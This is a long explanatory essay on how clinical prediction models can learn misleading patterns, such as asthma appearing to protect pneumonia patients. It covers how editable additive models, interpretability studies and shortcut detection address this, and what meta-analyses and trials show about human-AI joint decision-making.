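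Outside hospital, asthma is harmful. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* (Yeo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 19,319 South Korean adults with newly diagnosed asthma, followed for a median of almost nine years, died of respiratory disease at 2.6 times the rate of people of the same age and sex without asthma. This is compatible with the hospital studies, which compare only people who were ill enough, or whose doctors were worried enough, to be in hospital. Asthma can make a person more likely to die of lung disease even if asthmatics who reach hospital survive more often than other patients there.

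### What nobody knows about the 1980s records

The database treated unmentioned asthma as "no asthma", so gaps in the notes alone could have produced the pattern. Suppose that 1,000 asthmatic patients die at the same rate as everyone else, 11%, but the notes leave out asthma for half of the 110 who die, perhaps because they were too ill to describe their medical history. The records would then show 945 asthmatics and 55 deaths, a rate of 5.8%. Asthma would seem to halve the risk even though it had no effect. If staff had instead forgotten to record asthma at random, the omissions would have made any real difference look smaller. Nobody has reported how often the notes omitted asthma.

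The dataset's 46 variables also don't include treatments, admission to intensive care or the date symptoms began, so they can't show whether asthmatics survived because of intensive care, early arrival or the drugs they took at home. The record of survival is itself imperfect, because Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred them, or if they were still in hospital after 60 days.

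The records show that patients with a note of asthma died less often in hospital, but not that intensive care was the reason. The later studies suggest that it was at most part of the reason. No one knows how many of these patients would have died at home. The team didn't need to know this to reject the rule, because a serious possibility that it would kill people was enough.

### The same error in other models

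*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a related error in a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. As with asthma, a test against past records would not have revealed the error, because the model predicted costs well.

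When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the care that patients receive, which can change how accurate the model appears. If hospitals had followed the asthma rule in the invented example, deaths among asthmatics would have risen from 5% to 20%, and the model would soon have looked wrong. Other models can look right because of the harm they cause. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 60% chance of dying, and their doctors withhold intensive care because they believe treatment is futile. If 90% of the group then die, the model will separate those who die from those who survive even better than before.

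Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way while still ranking them well by risk after its introduction. They also show why it isn't reassuring when a model's probabilities match outcomes equally well before and after doctors start using it. If 60% of a group died before doctors saw the prediction and 60% die afterwards, using the model hasn't lowered the group's death rate. A doctor who judged a self-fulfilling model by her own patients' outcomes would come to trust it more, so experience wouldn't make her a better reviewer.

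### How to estimate the risk at home

Estimating the risk at home takes either a causal assumption or an experiment. Another study had already collected data on pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues planned to use that data to predict outcomes separately for each group. This replaces the risk at home with P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = home), the death rate among patients with findings x whom doctors actually sent home. The two are equal only if some patients with findings x went home, which nobody in the first dataset did, and if those patients were no healthier than the ones with the same recorded findings whom doctors admitted. The records aren't enough to confirm the second condition, and it would be false if doctors sent home only the asthmatics who looked well.

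Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would avoid that assumption, but the researchers had ruled it out as unethical. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that some had the model's advice and others didn't. The model would pass if the patients of doctors who used it did at least as well as other patients and more of them went home. Such a trial tests the model together with the doctor who reviews its advice, which is how hospitals would use it.

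A trial could still miss harm to a small group. Asthmatics made up 3.4% of the pneumonia patients whom Terraneo and colleagues studied, so sending every asthmatic home in the invented example would raise the overall death rate by only half a percentage point, from about 11%. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 60,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

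The error that Obermeyer and colleagues found is easier to fix, since developers can train a model to predict illness instead of cost wherever records measure illness directly. The asthma error has no such fix, because the data don't show how the asthma patients treated in hospital would have fared at home. An expert who changes the asthma term by hand also makes a causal assumption, based on her medical knowledge. She can be fairly sure that asthma shouldn't count in favour of sending a patient home, but she can't calculate from the hospital records how heavily it should count against doing so.

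## How can experts find and correct a misleading pattern before a model is used?

An expert can change the asthma term by hand only if the model has one. Logistic regression has one, but it gives each finding a single weight, so it can't represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs unless somebody first divides age into ranges. The neural network could represent such a risk, but it had no separate term for asthma. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records in 2015 has a term for every finding and can learn a curve for each.

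### A model made of curves

The model adds up one score per finding:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

If x₁ is a patient's age, f₁ is a curve that gives a score for every age. The constant β₀ is the same for every patient. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The model converts the total T back into a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^(−T)). Statisticians call this kind of model a generalised additive model, or GAM. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also trained a version called GA2M, which adds scores for a few pairs of findings, such as age and cancer. A doctor can read each curve from a graph and each pair's scores from a coloured map.

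The program builds each curve from many small decision trees. Each tree splits the patients by one finding, for instance at age 66, and gives each side a score that reduces the error left by earlier trees. The scores from all the trees for age add up to a stepped curve. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the records, which reduces the influence of chance patterns and shows how much each curve varies. The program also ranked all 1,035 pairs of findings by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and kept the top ten. The finished model had 56 terms.

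After training, the program shifts each curve up or down until its average over the training patients is zero, and adds the curve's original average to β₀. An expert can then delete a curve without changing the average log odds. If the age scores still averaged +0.5, deleting them would lower the average log odds by 0.5. Centring also makes the scores easier to read, since a score above zero raises a patient's predicted risk and a score below zero lowers it.

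On the 4,352 test patients, the readable models scored slightly higher than the others. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 and the GAM 0.854, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many large decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana said in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks the group had trained on the same data. Some of the GA2M's accuracy comes from the detail in its curves. When the researchers gave it age and other measurements as ranges set by the project's doctors, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

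### What the curves revealed

The new model assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, as it did to patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues suspected that better care explained these patterns too, and proposed to investigate before removing or editing the model's terms for these conditions.

Caruana adds heart disease to the list, and says the rule learner of the 1990s found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. He believes the neural network learned both patterns without anyone knowing. If he is right, the team's main worry about the network was justified, because they could have fixed its asthma error and still put heart patients at risk.

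The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero, its code for a normal or missing value.

Experts can realistically read every term in a model that has 56. The same paper describes a second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days and has more than 4,400 terms. At half a minute per term, reading them all would take about 37 hours. The researchers explained the model's predictions for three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a term that matters only to a small group can rank low on a measure that averages over all patients.

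### Changing the asthma score

Suppose that a patient's risk of death is 10% before the model counts her asthma. Her odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and her log odds are −2.20. With invented scores for asthma, the possible edits look like this:

| Asthma score | Log odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25, as learned from the records | −2.45 | 8.0% |
| 0, after an expert deletes the term | −2.20 | 10.0% |
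| +0.25, after an expert reverses it | −1.95 | 12.5% |

For a patient whose other findings put her at the clinicians' target of 1%, the same three scores give 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.3%. The change is tiny, but it could affect whether the model recommends sending her home.

Caruana and colleagues don't say how large a positive score should be, and it can't be calculated from the hospital records. In the previous section's invented example, asthma doubled the odds of dying at home, which corresponds to a score of about +0.7 and would raise the patient's risk from 10% to 18%. An expert who chose +0.25 would be right that asthma raises the risk but would badly underestimate the increase. Choosing zero is also a judgment about the risk, because it assumes that asthma makes no difference at home.

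Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem. An extension of the invented example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have asthma and 5% of them die, while 11% of the other 900 die. Suppose that 60 of the asthmatics and 40 of the others wheeze, and that wheezing has no effect on survival. The expected death rate is 7.4% among the 100 patients who wheeze and 10.7% among those who don't. A model trained without the asthma data will therefore treat wheezing as protective, and will underestimate the risk for the 60 asthmatics and 40 other patients who wheeze.

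Caruana advises keeping the suspect variable during training and editing the model afterwards. In the example, the asthma term then absorbs the whole pattern and the wheezing term stays at zero, so the expert can remove the pattern by deleting the asthma term. But the real pneumonia records may have missed some asthmatics, who could still make wheezing or chronic lung disease look protective. An expert who corrects one term therefore has to examine the terms for related findings too, including any that combine two variables. She also has to check again after every retraining, because the curves shift when developers add or remove variables.

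### Tools for editing

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit additive models without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise steadily or set it to zero. The program shows how the edit affects accuracy overall and for subgroups such as women, and keeps a log where the user can explain each change.

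The team, which included Caruana, used the program on a GA2M trained on the same pneumonia records. Three researchers discussed the curves with one physician on a video call, and one of the researchers made the edits. Based on this discussion, and without data on asthmatics treated at home, they set the asthma effect to zero. They called this a conservative choice, accepted that asthmatics might deserve a higher score, and left the question to further experiments.

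They also changed the age curve, in which the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. People who live that long might be unusually robust, or the drop might have been due to chance, because the records included so few patients of that age. The physicians feared that the lower predicted risk would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients used to measure accuracy. The model classified two more survivors as deaths, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

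We would expect a good edit to cause a small loss like this, since the test records contain the same misleading patterns as the training records. But a bad edit has the same effect, so the editor can't tell from the score whether she was right. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on past records as a secondary measure and say that a proper evaluation has to follow the edited model in use.

Some of their other edits depended on values as much as on medical facts. A physician on the team had trained a model on 26,564 children to predict which would receive treatment for sepsis. Its predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings are probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, because he preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the opposite direction,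 since false alarms are the greater danger there.

Editors can also disagree about the same curve. The team asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because people without debt have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still removed it, one to keep the curve moving in a single direction and the other because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another kept it, and another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts.

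In 2022, the team was still planning to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there. Their paper shows that physicians can find and change suspicious curves, but it has no results on whether these changes help patients.

### Do people notice faults when they look?

People can overlook faults in a model even when it is readable. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 data scientists. Each received a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had boosted decision trees with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

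The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that pointed towards them. For 10% of the high earners, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. When they asked how age was related to income, only four of the 11 participants spotted the problem. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and three objected to the arbitrary ranges for working hours. One noticed that three differently named job categories all meant federal employees. Ten saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but the researchers had asked about this directly, and the participants hardly needed the graphs to answer.

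Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. They conclude that people trust such tools too much and that few can accurately describe what the graphs show. Participants tended to favour using a model even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced participants were less inclined to.

Eleven people are too few for precise rates, and none of them was a doctor reading a medical model. The planted faults were also less obvious than a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia, which Caruana says anyone could question without medical training. But this is also a reason for caution about the asthma example, because readers have much less reason to question a misleading pattern that looks plausible, such as a slightly low score for heart disease.

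Seeing a model's workings can make it harder to catch a mistake in a particular case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some people saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom at New York prices, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

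In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This effect did not appear in the other experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

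Yet the researchers had used the same formula to design their test. They could see from it that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they chose an apartment that would expose this fault. The formula was useful for studying the model in advance, even though it hindered people who saw it while pricing an apartment. This supports reviewing the model separately from individual cases, although expert reviewers might cope better than the public with a formula beside each case.

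### Models without a list of terms

A network that reads X-rays takes in thousands of pixels, and no single pixel has a medical meaning for an expert to judge. Developers therefore use methods meant to explain a network after training. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of these methods. One highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Another measures how much the network relies on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The third finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

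The researchers planted misleading cues in training images. In one set of hand X-rays, for instance, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child who hadn't reached puberty. To check that the network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other groups and counted how often the network switched to the cue's group. They considered a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time.

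They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge networks that identified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty networks:

| What participants saw | Not warned about misleading cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
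| Highlighted image regions | 3 | 3 |
| Reliance on named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more doubtful, but without a warning the typical participant was undecided about a network that depended on an irrelevant cue. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method tended to reject it. That method requires the user to name the concept to test, so it can only confirm a suspicion somebody already has. The same was true of switching asthma on and off in the 1990s neural network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that highlighting often marked the planted cue in networks that didn't rely on it, which could lead a reviewer to reject a sound model.

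*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure these methods and gives a more favourable assessment, suggesting that some may reveal cues nobody suspected. Even then, a person has to notice the cue in the explanation and recognise that it is irrelevant.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The 408 images of COVID-19 patients came mostly from figures in scientific publications, while the 112,120 images without the disease came from a single American hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources could therefore serve as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the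 training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers used highlighting, which often marked the letters that show the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. In experiments, swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 pictures, also raised the predicted odds of disease.

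Highlighting was more useful here than in Adebayo's experiment, probably because the investigators already had a reason to look for a fault and didn't rely on the highlighted images alone. Outside data gave them that reason, because hospitals mark their X-rays differently. But as with the asthma error, good results in other hospitals don't prove that a model is sound. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, worked in both of their datasets.

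Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduced free software that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to inspect. The software makes it practical to review the data, but it doesn't show what a trained network has learned.

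Language models also have no short list of terms for an expert to read. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study of text classifiers in which the value of highlighting depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. A tester can also change "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's notes and compare the model's answers, but again she would think to do this only if she already suspected that asthma matters.

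### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions because, as Kaur and colleagues summarise her view, such explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does. The false alarms in Adebayo's experiment support her argument. An additive model avoids this problem because its predictions are calculated directly from its curves, so an expert who changes a curve knows exactly how the predictions will change. The GA2M had the best score on the pneumonia data, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. On the much larger hospital readmission data, its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees.

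These results come from tables of named findings, however, and don't carry over to images. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression on features that a network had extracted from the X-rays, and it did no better on images from new hospitals. A simple formula offers little protection if nobody can say what its inputs mean. DeGrave and colleagues recommend requiring explanation methods before clinical use, which would allow opaque models after an audit. Allowing only readable models could also deprive patients of an opaque one that had detected more cancers in a trial. And a readable model protects patients only if somebody reads it carefully, which Kaur's participants often failed to do.

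For tables of findings, the case for readable models is strong, because they lose little or no accuracy and experts can correct them. For images and free text, reviewers have to rely on outside data, checks of the training set and experiments on suspected cues. They could still miss a pattern that holds in every hospital and that nobody suspects.

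## Do people and models together decide better than either alone?

When experts review a model and miss a fault, the person who reviews individual cases has the last chance to catch it. Older research partly addresses whether that person improves the decisions. Psychologists compared expert judgment with formulas long before anyone tested how well the two work together, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

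### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts and forms a judgment, while in the mechanical method, a formula or fixed rule combines them. Meehl concluded that the 20 or so studies comparing the two methods strongly favoured the mechanical one. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he moved the question to the centre of applied psychology.

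By 1996, 136 studies had compared predictions by experts (the clinical method) with predictions by formula (the mechanical method). Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, with formulas doing substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl later estimated that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the expert (quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Neither method was clearly ahead in the remaining studies, which make up roughly half of the total.

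Meehl allowed one exception, for when someone knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most data, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the formula. Human review often relies on the same idea. For example, a model may classify a pneumonia patient as low-risk without any information on whether she has someone to look after her at home.

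The "broken leg" exception covers only rare, decisive facts. An expert who invokes it in every third case is probably overriding the formula on much weaker evidence. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

These studies set experts against formulas. They don't show how well an expert decides when she has the formula's answer in front of her.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

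Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that measured the performance of people alone, of an AI system alone and of the two together, and that reported enough detail to calculate the size of any difference. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work in English published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 separate comparisons. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, as in most human review.

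The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points and a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 also means that a randomly chosen person with the model outscores a randomly chosen person without it about two times in three.

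| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with model, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with model, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the model alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

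On average, people working with models did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was better alone. About 85% of the comparisons came from deciding tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options. In creating tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did worse on average in deciding tasks and better in creating tasks. The gain in creating tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Reviewing an automated decision is a deciding task.

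People did better with the model than without it in both of the table's last two rows, even though the results look opposite. Where the person was better than the model, the gain of 0.46 is the person's improvement over working alone. Where the model was better, people improved even more (0.74) but still finished 0.54 below the model. Very roughly, they closed a little over half the gap by taking some of the model's good advice and rejecting the rest.

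The gain from weaker models is more surprising. People seem to have picked out some of the cases in which the model was right and they were wrong. If they had just averaged their own answer with the model's, a less accurate model would have made their decisions worse.

### Why birds and hotel reviews gave opposite results

A pair can beat both of its members only if the two make mistakes on different cases and the person can tell whose answer to trust. A little algebra shows how much of each is necessary. Let b be the share of cases that both get right, p the share that only the person gets right, and m the share that only the model gets right. Alone, the person scores b + p and the model scores b + m. Suppose that the person keeps any answer on which they agree, and that in the cases where exactly one of them is right, she settles on the right answer a share t of the time. Then:

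accuracy of the pair = b + t(p + m)

The pair beats both members only if t is greater than the larger of p and m, divided by p + m.

The experiment with fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds shows both outcomes. Its accuracy figures don't reveal how far the errors overlapped, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most researchers compare the accuracy of people and language models without studying how their errors are distributed. The calculations below therefore assume that the person and the model make their mistakes independently:

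| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Model alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with model | 69% | 90% |
| Best possible result for the pair | 88% | 95% |
| Value of t needed to beat both | 69% | 61% |
| Value of t achieved | 60% | 86% |

On this assumption, a perfect judge of whom to trust would have reached 88% accuracy on the hotel reviews, 15 points above the model. People could see for themselves when the model was wrong about a bird, but they could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for overruling the model on reviews. When they disagreed with it, they made the right decision 60% of the time, and would have been right 69% of the time by always siding with the model.

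The overlap between people's errors and the model's matters as much as the judgment. If people had been wrong about every hotel review that the model got wrong, p would have been zero, and the pair couldn't have beaten the model's 73% even with perfect judgment.

### Objections to the average

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in its *Peer Review Information*. Most of the criticism concerned an earlier version, which reviewed only 25 papers and included new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers dropped those experiments and reviewed more papers.

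One referee's objection also applies to the final version. The referee argued that models already outperform people on average at some tasks, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend on bail, and that institutions keep people involved because they fear rare, extreme errors. An average score doesn't capture the benefit of preventing such errors. The researchers replied that future studies should weigh errors by their severity, and that the comparison with people alone is suitable for such high-stakes work.

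The experiments in the meta-analysis typically gave each participant about 30 cases. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, only about 3% of participants would see one. The average loss of 0.23 therefore doesn't rule out that reviewers prevent disasters, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The researchers originally used the term "weak synergy" for cases where people and models together do better than people alone. Another referee thought this was too modest an achievement to count as synergy, even weak synergy. People who use Google or Photoshop also do better than people working without them. The researchers changed the term to "augmentation".

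The opposite complaint about the synergy standard is that it is too demanding. Researchers learn whether the person or the model is more accurate by running the experiment, but a hospital may have to choose beforehand. Choosing between them by coin toss would give an expected accuracy of 64% on the hotel reviews and 77% on the birds, and the pair did better on both. An organisation that does not know which is more accurate can therefore reasonably combine them as a hedge. Chance also raises the standard slightly when the person and the model are about equally good, because the pair is compared with whichever happened to score higher.

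Organisations can often find out whether their people and models decide better together than alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work, and the article suggests randomised experiments that compare people, the AI and the combination. This is good advice when the correct answer later becomes known, but it is harder to follow when the decision affects the outcome, as it did in the pneumonia records.

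The average also combines accuracy with other measures of quality, doctors with students and paid online participants, and tests using 15 images with tests using 500. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Leaving out any single paper, experiment or comparison still gave an average between −0.28 and −0.19, so the loss doesn't depend on any one of them. But the average gives little guidance on whether a particular hospital would gain or lose.

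Publication bias is unlikely to explain the loss, because journals would presumably prefer to publish studies of successful combinations. But it may have inflated the gain over people alone, since statistical tests showed signs of it there.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, so the loss may have been disappearing.

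The same team's later synthesis of experiments with generative AI doesn't support this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the studies had appeared in the earlier meta-analysis. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers.

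AI agents carried out this synthesis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI agent built on another company's model also repeated some of the work. Its decisions matched the originals for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for them. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but models from different companies can misread a study in the same way.

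The newer evidence also bears on the objection that experiments with untrained volunteers are a poor guide to how professionals perform. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. In the later analysis, paid online participants gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments that rely on them may understate how much AI helps professionals. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task. However, these patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

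*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment with recent models on 3,163 test items, with three human answers to each item under each form of assistance. On one set of 717 items, people were right 46.1% of the time alone and 50.2% of the time with one kind of help from Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Sonnet alone was right 53.4% of the time.

The researchers also tried automatic rules for choosing between the human answer and Sonnet's. The best rule only matched Sonnet's own score of 53.4%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or Sonnet had it would have scored 70.4%. People and Sonnet were often right about different items, but neither the people nor the rules could reliably tell which answer to use.

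### Does experience help?

People might get better at telling when to trust a model if they found out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants this feedback. Participants learned the correct answers in only ten of them. A typical study consisted of one session, with no practice or feedback.

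In studies without this feedback, people and models together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). With feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.12), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the model explained its answers, with g at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations had made no significant difference in the original analysis, perhaps because participants could seldom check whether a persuasive explanation came with a correct answer.

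The positive result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign feedback.

Even if feedback works in the laboratory, many real reviewers won't receive it. A doctor who overrides a model and admits a pneumonia patient never learns how the patient would have done at home. If the patient recovers, the doctor can't tell whether the override was necessary.

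Experience can also make reviewers worse, for instance by making them complacent or tired of constant alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors who have never used a model diagnose 80% of patients correctly. The figure is 88% when they first use it and 84% after a year of constant use, and if the hospital then takes the model away, it falls to 76%. Assume that nothing else changes during the year:

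| Effect | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use with first use | −4 points |
| Global | Long use with no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Withdrawal after long use with no use | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A laboratory session of 30 cases mostly measures the immediate effect, so in this example the estimated benefit would be twice what the hospital eventually gets. With feedback and good judgment, habituation could instead be positive, and a short experiment would then underestimate the benefit.

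Longer trials can also mislead if they randomise patients, so that each doctor sees the model's advice for some patients and not for others. Using the model may change how a doctor decides without it. If mixed use affected the doctors in the example as much as constant use, they would score 84% with the model and 76% without it, an apparent gain of eight points. But doctors who had never seen the model would have scored 80%, so half of that gain comes from the decline in their own skill among doctors who used it.

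Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising doctors instead. Some would always have the model, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates all four effects. However, this design measures the global effect less precisely than a simpler trial that gives half the doctors the model throughout, so it can require more doctors. It also assumes that the model stays the same during the trial. If developers update it halfway through, a change in results could come from the new version or from the doctors' growing experience.

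## Do doctors and patients do better when a model advises?

Researchers can easily test a model's advice by giving doctors written cases and marking their answers. Testing whether patients recover better takes thousands of patients, and few studies have tried. Several of the written-case studies also mark the model's own answers, which is an advantage for judging human review. The trials with patients compare doctors who have a model's advice with doctors who don't, and none includes a group in which the model decides alone.

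### Written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients but had never been published. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For each case, a doctor had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and suggest next steps. The graders didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4.

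The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, even though the model scored 92% on its own.

The model's 92% score is limited evidence of diagnostic skill. It comes from 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over doctors without GPT-4 runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers refined their instructions to the model before the test, while the doctors had no training in how to question it. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, and most of the rest were for written reasoning, which a language model can produce at length in seconds. Each case was also a summary by a clinician who had already interviewed and examined the patient.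 Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients without a doctor.

Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, notes that the trial tested neither explanation. The review adds that the trial's confidence interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

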